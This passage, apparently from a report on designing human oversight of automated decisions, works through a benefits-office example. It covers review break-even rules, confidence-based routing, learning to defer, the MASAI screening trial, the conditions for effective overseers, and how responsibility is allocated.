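If review cost nothing, the required ratio would be (1 − *p*)/*p* multiplied by *B*/*A*. The factor *B*/*A* lowers the required ratio when the system recommends stopping a payment, because catching an error saves someone's income, while a false override only lets a payment continue. It raises the ratio when the system recommends renewal, because a false override takes away money that the claimant should have had.

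In the earlier example, 10 of the 100 recommended stops and 40 of the 900 recommended renewals are wrong. If all errors counted equally, reviewers would need a ratio above 9 for stops and above 21.5 for renewals. If the office considers one wrong stop as bad as five wrong renewals, the required ratios become 1.8 for stops and 107.5 for renewals. Reviewers with a ratio of 20 should therefore check the stops but not the renewals.

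| Arrangement (40 per cent caught, 2 per cent falsely overturned) | Wrong stops | Wrong renewals | Total errors | Total with wrong stops counted five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 10 | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Reviewers check all 1,000 cases | 23 | 26 | 49 | 142 |
| Reviewers check only the 100 stops | 6 | 42 | 48 | 72 |

Full review reduces the number of errors by one but increases the weighted harm by more than half. Checking only the stops results in fewer errors and less weighted harm than full review, and at 3.6 minutes per case it requires one reviewer instead of ten.

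The weight of five is a moral judgement and cannot be calculated. An office unsure of it can find the weight at which its decision would change. Here, checking the stops is worthwhile even if the two errors are equally bad, so the office can act without agreeing on an exact weight.

If the ten reviewers together cost, for illustration, €2,000 a day, checking everything costs €2,000 for the single error it removes. Few managers would approve that as a separate budget line, but they can easily approve it by default when it is listed only as "human oversight".

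### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Many systems attach a confidence score to each recommendation. Suppose the 200 cases with the lowest scores contain 35 of the office's 50 errors. If reviewers open only those cases, they have 18 minutes for each. Assume the extra time raises their catch rate to 70 per cent and leaves false overrides at 2 per cent. They correct 24 or 25 errors and create about 3. About 29 wrong decisions remain, including the 15 in the 800 unopened cases. The same ten people now reduce the number of errors by about 21 a day, at roughly €94 per error.

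Splitting the original full review into the same two groups shows why it achieved so little:

| | 200 least certain cases | Other 800 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 35 | 15 |
| Ratio needed to break even | 4.7 | 52 |
| Errors corrected at a 40 per cent catch rate | 14 | 6 |
| Errors created at a 2 per cent false-override rate | 3 | 16 |
| Net change in errors | 11 fewer | 10 more |

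Reviewers reduced errors among the 200 uncertain cases but added almost as many among the other 800. If they had stopped opening the 800, without spending longer on the 200, errors would have fallen from 49 to about 39. The longer reviews account for the rest of the improvement. This assumes that reviewers catch errors at the same rate in both groups, which an office should check. Errors with high confidence scores might be easier to spot, if the file plainly contradicts them, or they might be harder to spot.

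Routing also matters when people have a veto, and the order of the cases can matter more than the length of the veto window. If the office holds all 1,000 decisions overnight and reviewers open 200 at random, they see about 10 errors, and about 47 remain after the review. If reviewers start with the least certain cases instead, the number remaining falls to 29.

Routing cases by confidence can miss errors in the data, because a system usually calculates its confidence from the same data as its recommendation. If an employer's return records a claimant's income at ten times the true amount, the claimant appears to be far over the limit, and the system recommends stopping the payment, with a confidence score near 100%. That score doesn't reflect the chance that the record is wrong, so the case looks easy and nobody opens the payslip that would show the true income.

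In breast screening, for example, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of software that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds after a clear result, the share was about 45 per cent in both versions. The upgrade was therefore better at picking out cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not those they missed. Some of the missed cancers were probably invisible at the time. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites studies in which only 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

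*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves a more general limit for fixed rules that turn the probabilities given by two or more predictors into one yes-or-no answer. Even if each predictor is calibrated, so that events given a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time, a rule can guarantee doing at least as well as the least accurate predictor only if it in effect always follows the same one. Even very high confidence does not make it safe to switch to another predictor. The theorem is about the worst case, so routing may still usually work, but confidence scores alone cannot guarantee success. An office therefore has to find out how its own system's errors and its staff's errors overlap.

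To check the system's confident decisions, the office needs to review a random sample of the cases that no person would otherwise see. One reviewer could examine 20 of the 800 automatic decisions each day, spending 18 minutes on each, which would leave the other nine reviewers about 16 minutes for each uncertain case. In a month of 20 working days, the sample would cover 400 cases and contain seven or eight errors. If a faulty data feed tripled the error rate, it would contain about 22. Reviewing the sample would correct hardly any of the system's errors, but without it the office might never discover that the confident decisions were unsound.

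### Learning to defer

A low confidence score shows that the system may be wrong, but not that a person would do better. *Learning to defer* is a family of methods that compare the system with a person. Designers train a model on past cases with known correct answers and records of what people decided. For each new case, the model estimates how likely the system and a person each are to be right. It passes the case to a person only if their advantage is large enough to justify the time they would spend on it.

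A system might have a 70 per cent chance of being right on each of two claims. One concerns a missed interview, and past reviewers got such cases right 90 per cent of the time by telephoning the claimant. The other depends on a lost document, and reviewers got those cases right only 65 per cent of the time. Routing by confidence would send both claims to a person, while learning to defer would send only the one about the missed interview. Learning to defer might also send a claim on which the system has a 90 per cent chance of being right, if reviewers nearly always got that type right.

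Alves, Leitão and colleagues, cited in *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), extend the idea to several experts, errors that differ in seriousness, and limits on workload. This brings it closer to a real office, where the best reviewer for disputed absences cannot review them all.

The method depends on good records of human performance. The office has many past human decisions but few verified answers, and a model trained to predict what reviewers decided would learn their mistakes along with their skill. Past records may also become a poor guide to how reviewers perform once the routing begins. Someone who used to see a mixture of easy and hard files will now receive only hard ones, and may become more careful, more suspicious or more tired.

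### Measuring how people respond to the system

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a way to predict that response without testing every possible configuration. They consider yes-or-no classification in which an AI gives a calibrated probability, *x*, that the answer is yes. The key quantity is *V*(*x*), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after being told *x*. They call *V* a *sufficient statistic* because, under their assumptions, a designer who knows *V* and how often the AI produces each value of *x* needs no other information about how people think.

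If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The designer should automate the decision where *V*(*x*) is lower than that and leave it to a person where *V*(*x*) is higher. What the person should be told depends on the shape of *V*. If the curve is convex (bends upwards), people do best on average when they see the AI's exact assessment. If it bends downwards over some range, a vaguer signal can be better, for instance because an exact one makes people stop examining the case themselves.

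To estimate *V*, the researchers asked 1,501 people in the United States to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements, and for each one saw the probability that it was true according to GPT-4o, a leading language model when the experiment ran in 2024. Participants could search the web and earned more for correct answers. When the AI's assessment was 50 per cent, they were right 62 per cent of the time, so they clearly improved on it. When its assessment was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, they would have done better by following it.

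The researchers used this curve to predict the accuracy of several configurations, and then tested them on new participants:

| Configuration | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI assessments | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three coarse signals | 73.2% | 72.5% |
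| The AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest without its assessment | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| The AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest with its assessment | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3 per cent, slightly better than when people had the final say on every statement. Dividing the statements between people and the AI did better than either. Most of the benefit came from deciding who handled which statement. Once the AI had taken the statements it was confident about, showing people its assessment of the others added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

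Participants did badly on confident cases mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they marked as certainly false, 29 per cent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting any undue distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1 points. The radiologists in an earlier study that Agarwal co-wrote instead gave the AI too little weight. Training that helps one group could be useless for another, so an office should measure its own staff before choosing its training.

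The approach also lets designers predict the effect of switching to a different AI without running a new experiment. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026 that could search the web, the predicted accuracy of full automation rises to 86.4 per cent. The best configuration still sends 13.9 per cent of statements to people, down from 45.5 per cent, but this adds only about 0.4 points. Having people decide everything with the AI's help would lower accuracy to 83.0 per cent. These predictions assume that people respond to a stated probability the same way whichever model produced it.

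A benefits office should be careful with that assumption. The method works best when the person and the AI draw on largely separate information, as they did in this experiment. A reviewer who reads the same file as the system will tend to share its mistakes, but one who can telephone claimants might beat the system over a much wider range than amateurs checking Wikipedia facts did. To estimate its own *V*, the office would have to show reviewers calibrated probabilities instead of a bare "stop" or "renew", and establish the right answer for a sample of cases at each probability level. The method also allows objectives other than accuracy, so the office could use a measure that counts wrong stops more heavily.

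### A trial of a new configuration in Sweden

The best field evidence for changing how people and the system divide decisions comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in southwest Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there, and the second can see the first one's assessment. Double reading finds more cancers than single reading, but it takes a lot of radiologists' scarce time, most of it spent on women who do not have cancer.

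The trial described by Lång and colleagues used an AI score to decide how many radiologists read each examination. The software scored mammograms from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of them at each level. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Readers could see the score throughout. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images without marks, then with marks on suspicious areas. They were told to recall women with scores in the top 1 per cent for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

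Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard double reading.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Total screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
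| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings than under double reading and found 338 cancers, compared with 262, with no significant increase in false alarms.

A higher detection rate could have come from finding more harmless cancers while still missing dangerous ones, so the main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results in January 2026. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent. The rate was 12 per cent lower,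 with a plausible range from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The new procedure therefore met the criterion, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. The extra detections included more cancers confined to the milk ducts or lobules (68 compared with 45), some of which never become dangerous. About half of that increase was high-grade cases, which are more worrying.

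MASAI changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from routing and how much from the marks, the visible scores or the instruction about the top 1 per cent. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone. In a different study, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists did, and so did one radiologist plus AI, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. ScreenTrustCAD also tried a form of independent double judgment, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, and any examination the AI scored above a set threshold went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This found more cancers than conventional reading.

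England began a larger trial in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

The benefits office can borrow the principle from MASAI more safely than the details. At least one person still read every woman's mammogram, so the trial changed which mammograms got a second reader and did not automate any decisions. Women who were recalled also had further tests before anyone received a diagnosis. The benefits office has no similar second stage to catch a wrongly stopped payment unless it creates one.

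### A procedure for choosing

The institution can use the calculations to compare configurations only after it has ruled out those that do not fit the decision. It can rule out most of these by asking five questions, in this order.

1. What is the person there to achieve? If the institution would drop the role as soon as it stopped reducing errors, the break-even rule can decide. If it wants one of the other roles, it should identify the cases where a person must act and reserve time for those before allocating the rest. Legal minimums come in here too.
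2. Can the institution undo a mistake? Decisions with irreversible effects need a person before they take effect, through mandatory approval, double judgment or a human deciding alone. What counts is the effect on the person.
3. How long can the decision wait? If harm from delay begins before a reviewer could finish, approval will not work. A veto will not work either if the window is shorter than the time it takes to understand the case. That leaves limits set in advance, with audits and appeals afterwards.
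4. How many cases are there for the available staff? Divide the minutes by the cases. If the answer is less than a proper review takes, spreading people evenly will produce signatures, and the institution should route cases or automate some of them.
5. Who knows something that the system does not? If staff can find it out, send them the *types* of case where it matters, whatever the confidence score. If only the claimant knows, contact them before deciding or make appeals very easy. If nobody does, human review offers only a second opinion on the same data.

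For each type of case, the institution should then estimate the error rate, catch rate and false-override rate of each remaining option and apply the break-even rule. It should also keep a random sample of everything it automates.

In the benefits office, this would probably lead to a mix of automatic and human decisions. The system could automatically approve high-confidence renewals of straightforward income claims, with staff checking a daily sample. A person would decide disputed absences even when the system's confidence was high, because the data rarely include the reason for the absence. Staff would also have to approve any recommendation to stop benefits before it took effect, since a family may not be able to survive a month of wrongly stopped payments. They would spend their remaining time on the uncertain renewals.

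A goal other than accuracy can justify a different division of decisions. Suppose the office decides that nobody should lose a payment without first speaking to an official who can change the outcome. All 100 recommended stops then need a conversation, including those that are almost certainly correct. At 36 minutes each, the conversations take up all the officials' time for the day. If officials catch 70 per cent of the wrong stops and overturn 2 per cent of the correct ones, about 45 errors remain, compared with 29 under routing by confidence. About 42 of the 45 are payments that wrongly continue. The office therefore accepts about 16 more errors a day so that it can hold the 100 conversations, and it can defend that choice openly if it believes they justify the extra errors.

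The break-even rule does not work for assessing staff who only explain decisions, because their catch rate and false-override rate are both zero. Accountability can also outweigh the rule's result if the law requires, or the public expects, a named official to decide every stopped payment, even where the system alone would make fewer mistakes.

The office can still take the numbers into account. If the conversations took 27 minutes on average instead of 36, reviewers would have 900 minutes left, enough to spend 18 minutes on each of the 50 least certain renewals.

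## Writing the overseer's job: authority, knowledge, time and responsibility

The benefits office has decided which cases people will handle, but it still has to write down what those people may do, what they must know, how much time they get and what they will be responsible for. A role can look sound on an organisation chart and still fail because any one of these is inadequate.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories. Client advisers had formal authority to overrule it, but they rarely did, and in practice they often could not. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* lists excessive workloads, insufficient training, unclear guidelines and organisational pressure as the reasons they could not. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, adds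 in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that advisers had a handbook stating that the system recorded every change they made. A trainer had also warned them not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

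- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- *Self-control*: the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to do what the role is for.

An overseer is effective if and only if all four hold.

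A reviewer lacks causal power if clicking "override" only adds a note that nobody reads before the payments go out. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, as distinct from a real but unattractive option, such as a stop button that halts a whole production line. The system did accept the Polish advisers' corrections, so they seem to have been closer to the second situation, and a better override button would not have helped them much.

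Overseers can lack epistemic access even when they spot an error, because they may not know how to correct it. In an example from the Dutch authority, a manager receives an automated warning about an underperforming employee and sees that the system has attached it to the wrong person, but nobody has told the manager how to change the record. Boeing assumed that pilots would handle any unusual situation involving MCAS, software that adjusted the 737 MAX's stabiliser. According to the EDPS, poor transparency and inadequate training left pilots struggling to override it in emergencies, which contributed to two fatal crashes.

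Sterz and colleagues illustrate the need for self-control with someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. This overseer may have a working stop button and know when to press it, but still fail to press it in time, more because of the job than any personal failing.

Overseers can have the wrong intentions because of prejudice, as with a racist who oversees university admissions and overturns high rankings for applicants of colour. Their employer can also instruct them to act wrongly. The Dutch authority describes an insurance claims intermediary that tells its assessors not to decide for the policyholder too often. An assessor who obeys has power, knowledge and full concentration, but uses them for the wrong purpose.

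Sterz and colleagues deliberately keep these conditions vague. They don't specify how much knowledge is "sufficient", which differs between a factory robot and a benefits claim. Their focus on risk is also better suited to an overseer who corrects errors than to one who only explains decisions.

The conditions are more useful for diagnosing why a role is failing than for certifying that it works. If reviewers keep approving wrong stops, the office can check each condition before it pays for more training. It should also check what reviewers know about the system's inputs. Sterz and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act's list of what overseers must be able to do includes interpreting the output but doesn't mention the input. A reviewer who doesn't know that the system takes incomes from employers' returns, and not from payslips, has little reason to look for a payslip.

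### Dividing the job into layers

One person can rarely meet all four conditions for every kind of failure. Reviewers miss patterns that appear only in monthly figures, and the analyst who studies those figures never speaks to claimants.

Gaube and colleagues therefore divide the work into two layers. The *task layer* contains the task, the AI system, its users, and the rules and structures around them. The *oversight layer* contains the people who oversee the task layer, their tools, and the way their work is organised. This second layer usually has three parts. People doing *real-time oversight* correct or halt individual outputs before they cause harm. Those doing *systemic oversight* look for patterns across many cases and can have the system, the rules or the staffing changed. Those doing *compliance oversight* enforce legal and contractual duties. In all three parts, people monitor,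 assess risk, decide, intervene, and pass on what they cannot fix themselves.

The framework comes with a documentation template that has headings for each component and step. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, software transcribes recorded interviews and scores how well each applicant fits the job. Poor audio leads to transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower applicants' scores. A hiring manager watches individual applicants, a technician watches the overall figures, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems are unfair.

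Completing the form revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The finished version does not clearly remove this risk, because both the technician and the compliance officers may stop the software, and all of them decide according to their training, duties and discretion. Each could reasonably wait for someone else to act. The exercise shows that the form can expose gaps, but the four examples do not test whether offices that use it then oversee their systems better.

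A short version for the benefits office might look like this. It uses the mixed arrangement, in which the system renews straightforward claims and people decide the rest. The figures are illustrative.

| Role | May do | Must know | Time | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight reviewers (real-time) | Correct any of 100 recommended stops and 60 disputed or uncertain cases a day, and telephone claimants | Which data the system used, and how often it is wrong | 18 minutes a case | Errors they had the evidence and time to catch |
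| One auditor (systemic) | Check 20 automatic renewals a day, and send errors back for correction | The correct standard, and results for each group of claimants | 18 minutes a case | An honest sample and prompt warnings |
| Duty manager (systemic) | Halt the system | The halt rule, and what a halt does to payments | On call throughout the working day | Halting too late, or not at all |
| Appeals officer | Reverse any decision, including a reviewer's | The original reasons and the claimant's own evidence | 36 minutes for each of ten appeals | A fresh look at the case |
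| Compliance officer | Require changes to the process | The law, complaints and the auditor's figures | One day a week | Whether the office meets its legal duties |
| Director | Change staffing or targets, or withdraw the system | A summary of all the above | A monthly review | The whole arrangement |

The reviewers, auditor and appeals officer use all 3,600 minutes that the office had for its original ten reviewers. The other three roles need additional staff time, and an office that doesn't budget for it will probably have nobody free to fill them.

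Permission to "halt the system" needs more detail than a form usually has room for. Suppose the auditor's monthly sample of 400 cases normally contains about eight errors. Halting at 16 errors would cause a false alarm in fewer than one month in a hundred, but would almost always catch a fault that tripled the error rate. The duty manager should also be free to act immediately on an obvious fault, such as a feed that multiplies incomes by ten.

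If halting the system froze every claimant's payment until somebody opened their file, the halt could easily do more harm than the fault, and no sensible manager would use it. The office could instead extend every payment a month at a time while the system is down. Some people would receive money they were not entitled to, but the duty manager could halt the system without stopping everyone's payments.

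Reviewers will often be the first to notice a fault. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that organisations responding to the Dutch authority's consultation wanted to know what specific steps assessors can take when they doubt an algorithm. The benefits office could let any reviewer request a halt in writing, require the duty manager to reply within an hour, and treat a missing reply as approval.

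### What regulators want in the job description

The Dutch Data Protection Authority adopted its final guidance on 23 July 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, 2025). Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) links to an English version. Designers should work from this text rather than the March consultation draft, which still circulates. The final guidance calls for manageable workloads, genuine authority to override, documented policies and monitoring that includes override rates. In *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the authority notes that the guidance leaves open what counts as a "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR and when a decision affects someone significantly.

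The draft's questions are easy to turn into a job description. Can assessors correct the data as well as the result? Could they make the decision without the algorithm? Do they know how the output would change if one variable changed, and which groups the system flags more often? May they contact the person concerned? The authority warns that a request for more information can itself be a burden, so training should cover when one is worthwhile.

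The authority also recommends trying out the process with assessors before launch, to learn how long a review takes and what knowledge they lack. The benefits office would then base its time per case on watching people work instead of dividing minutes by cases. Where nobody knows both the subject and the algorithm well enough, the authority suggests a "team in the loop", in which specialists in each work together.

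In its checklist, the EDPS (2026) advises organisations to re-evaluate the oversight protocol when the system changes, because new logic can make old training obsolete. Reviewers who met the break-even rule before an upgrade may also fail it afterwards. After a failure, the EDPS advises organisations to analyse the root cause and use the lessons in training. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the checklist also covers escalation, appeals and the operators' authority to suspend the system. The firm warns that many projects are fragile because the real workflow gives the person in the loop too little time and information.

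### When the operator is also the overseer

The reviewers in the table have two jobs. They are part of the process, because no payment stops without their approval, and the office also relies on them to notice when the process is going wrong.

Baum and Laux warn that people who operate a process become familiar with it but can lose the critical distance that oversight needs. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also prevent unfairness. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who seem less suitable, the manager cannot do both jobs well. At the benefits office, a reviewer who reports that the system misreads sick notes also admits approving some of its mistakes, and will fall behind on the day's cases while writing the report.

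Baum and Laux propose an architectural remedy and an epistemic one. The architectural remedy is to accept that front-line staff have a compromised view and put someone structurally independent in the systemic or compliance layer. In the benefits office, the auditor should therefore not report to whoever is responsible for the backlog. The epistemic remedy is to build in a check that exposes disagreement between the operator's judgement and an independent benchmark. The office could have someone who has not seen the recommendation decide some cases from scratch, then show the reviewer where the answers differ.

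Baum and Laux acknowledge that neither remedy removes the conflict. A separate overseer may not be independent either. They describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and, after long exposure to it, has come to recognise danger as the system does. The clinician can override any alert but will tend to miss what the system misses. An auditor who learned benefits work entirely by reading the system's recommendations would have the same weakness, so there is a reason to recruit at least one auditor who learned the work another way.

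### Building in distrust

Overseers can also be careless, biased or too close to the people they check. In separate work, Laux addresses this with six principles for overseers of AI, mainly in the public sector. They adapt an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Citizens can trust officials more readily because elections, courts and divided powers guard against misconduct.

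| Principle | What it means for oversight | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The institution shows, with evidence, that its overseers can do the job | Evidence on fairness depends on contested standards |
| Periodical mandates | Auditors rotate, so that they do not grow dependent on a client | Rotation loses expertise |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide, so that one person's bias or bad motive matters less | Groups can polarise or amplify errors |
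| Limited competence of institutions | No single oversight body holds all the power | Power may move to a less capable body |
| Justiciability and accountability | People affected can appeal or go to court | They need reasons before they can contest anything |
| Transparency | The public can see how oversight works and how well | Lay people must be able to understand it |

Laux expects the principles to help more with bad incentives than with lack of skill. For example, requiring a second person to sign a decision makes corruption harder, but two people are too few for their separate errors to cancel out, so Laux would add a third if the aim were better judgement. The benefits office can't afford three reviewers for every case, but it could use a panel of three for the few appeals that depend on whether an excuse was good enough, and let one officer handle those that depend on a payslip.

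Distrusting reviewers can discourage them from correcting the algorithm, as happened in the Polish offices. Advisers there were closely scrutinised when they made corrections, so the safe course was never to make one. If the benefits office wants reviewers to justify their decisions, it should ask for reasons on a random sample of approvals as well as overrides. Otherwise, reviewers can avoid paperwork by agreeing with the algorithm.

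### When the reviewer disagrees with the institution

So far, a reviewer with fitting intentions has meant one who wants what the role is meant to achieve, but reviewers also have their own views about fairness. *Challenging the Human-in-the-Loop in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev et al., 2024) distinguishes the strategic decision-maker, who introduces an algorithm to pursue certain goals, from the practical decision-maker, who oversees its recommendations and makes the final decisions. People usually assume that the practical decision-maker corrects the algorithm, but this person can also defeat the goals it was meant to serve. In a test on a benchmark dataset, the practical decision-maker had a significant effect even when allowed to change only a limited number of recommendations.

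Suppose one of the eight reviewers believes that nobody should lose a benefit over a missed interview, and renews every such claim. Many people would sympathise, but a claimant's income would then depend on a one-in-eight chance of being assigned that reviewer. Another reviewer might believe just as sincerely that the office is too lenient. If the office lets the first reviewer act on private conviction, it has no principled way to stop the second from doing the same.

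Requiring strict obedience would be no better. The insurance assessors who turned down claims on instruction were obedient, and so were the professionals in the European Commission's experiment who described putting their company ahead of fairness. The Dutch authority's draft says training should not encourage assessors to adjust decisions to suit the organisation's interests, such as keeping customers.

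How a reviewer should handle a disagreement depends on what it is about. If the reviewer thinks the system has a fact wrong, they should correct it, whatever the manager would prefer. If the rule itself calls for judgement, as "good reason for absence" does, the office employs the reviewer partly for their own view of what is fair, although colleagues should compare cases so that their standards don't drift apart. If the reviewer objects to the rule, for example because the office counts one wrong stop as equal to five wrong renewals and they would say ten, they should apply the office's figure and challenge it openly. If they used their own figure, it would apply only to the claimants whose files they happened to open, whereas the director can change the figure for everyone.

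If an instruction appears unlawful, however, the reviewer should refuse to sign, leave the payment running and send the case to the compliance officer. The reviewer should do the same when an unwritten target contradicts the office's published purpose. Reviewers owe their loyalty to the institution's publicly adopted purpose, which a manager does not change by asking for fewer successful claims in a meeting.

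### Who takes the blame

When a family loses its home after a wrongly stopped payment, the log will show which reviewer approved the stop and when, but probably not who decided that 3.6 minutes was enough for each case.

A person whose main role in a process is to absorb legal blame is sometimes called a *liability sponge*. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names a broader pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person nearest to an automated system's failure takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because investigators start with the last human action, which is the easiest to find. Gaube and colleagues cite Elish when they warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures by designers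 and organisations.

An office cannot make reviewers morally responsible for an error through their contracts if they lacked the power to change the decision or the knowledge to see that it was wrong. This follows from the account of Sterz and colleagues, who hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. These are also the first three of their four conditions for effective oversight, so they can define an effective overseer as a morally responsible one who also has fitting intentions.

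A reviewer's responsibility should not exceed their authority, knowledge or time, and whichever is scarcest sets the limit. Full authority over a case does not make up for a missing document. Time is included because authority and knowledge are useless without it. A reviewer who has access to a payslip but no time to open it doesn't know what it contains.

Under the office's original arrangement, reviewers missed 20 wrong recommendations a day. Suppose that in 8 of those cases the file lacked the decisive document, in 7 the reviewer did not have time to get to it, and in 5 the reviewer read it and approved the recommendation anyway. The reviewers should answer for the last 5 errors.

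One objection is that nobody is now responsible for the other 15. The reviewer blames the workload, the manager blames the budget and the supplier blames the data. They all offer the family sympathy, but none of them accepts responsibility. This does happen, and a named official who takes the blame at least gives the family someone to confront.

But the people who decided which documents would go into the file and those who set the pace of work are responsible for the 15 errors. They had the authority that the reviewers lacked, and the office can name them in the template beside the reviewers. Sharing responsibility does not diminish it. According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer and a deployer can both be responsible for the same risk. The office should answer to the claimant for all 20 errors, correcting the decision and repaying the money without making the family work out whose fault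 it was. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens likewise insists that ultimate responsibility stay with the organisation and not rest on the assessor alone.

The rule seems to reward ignorance. A reviewer who never opens the file can plead a lack of knowledge, and so can a manager who never asks for the error rate. The rule therefore has to count what people could have found out with the time and authority they had. It also has to require people to report problems. Once a manager has been told in writing that the reviews need more time, responsibility for the consequences shifts from the reviewer to the manager. To help apply the rule, the office's logs should record each day's caseload and the documents available in each file, as well as the name of whoever clicked "approve".

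Overseers who face less blame might take less care. Sterz and colleagues think that feeling accountable can make overseers more attentive, but they expect some to avoid overriding the system if they must report each override and would struggle to justify it. The Dutch authority wants assessors to be free to go against the algorithm without being punished for honest mistakes, while the organisation still checks the quality of their work. This approach seems about right, provided the checks lead to help more often than to discipline.

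### The people around the overseer

An overseer's authority, knowledge and time all come from other people. An override has an effect because the payments team acts on it, and a warning is useful only if the duty manager trusts the person who gives it. Reviewers will decide whether to report that 3.6 minutes is too short based less on the job description than on what happened to the last person who complained. On this relational view, an office that looks only at the individual reviewer and their screen will miss much of what makes oversight work.

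In air traffic control, another case Gaube and colleagues worked through, oversight is spread across such relations. Controllers check the software's predictions as they guide aircraft, and hand flights over to colleagues in neighbouring sectors. Supervisors watch the load across sectors and can merge or split them when a controller has too much or too little to do. The team coordinates through shared displays and flight strips, so automating one task can disrupt how its members divide the work, even if the software performs that task well. Gaube and colleagues also list unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors as a way for oversight to fail.

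Workplace relations can also undermine oversight. The Dutch authority warns that assessors in a strongly hierarchical organisation may not feel free to contradict an algorithm, and that monitoring assessors can make them less willing to question it openly. It suggests letting them ask one another for help and giving them access to a confidential adviser.

The benefits office could set aside half an hour a week for the reviewers, auditor and appeals officer to go through decisions that turned out to be wrong. With ten people attending, this would take 300 minutes of staff time, or about as long as 17 reviews. The appeals officer would bring the payslips that claimants had produced, the auditor would say whether the same error was appearing in automatic renewals, and the reviewers could explain what the file looked like when they approved it.

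## Keeping reviewers attentive and independent

A reviewer with full authority, a complete file and time to read it may still approve a wrong decision. The 27 radiologists who read mammograms with AI suggestions had the skill to interpret the images. Sánchez explains that their first ten suggestions were all right, which built trust, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers classified correctly fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent. Experience protected readers only partly, as the share fell from 82 to 46 per cent among the very experienced. The system was simulated and no patient depended on the answers, so the fall might be smaller in a clinic.

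### Why competent people miss errors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a task because people do it unreliably, then ask a person to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Green makes the same point about staff who check an algorithm. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes a 2025 seminar at which Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg argued that many of the "new" problems in overseeing AI are not so new.

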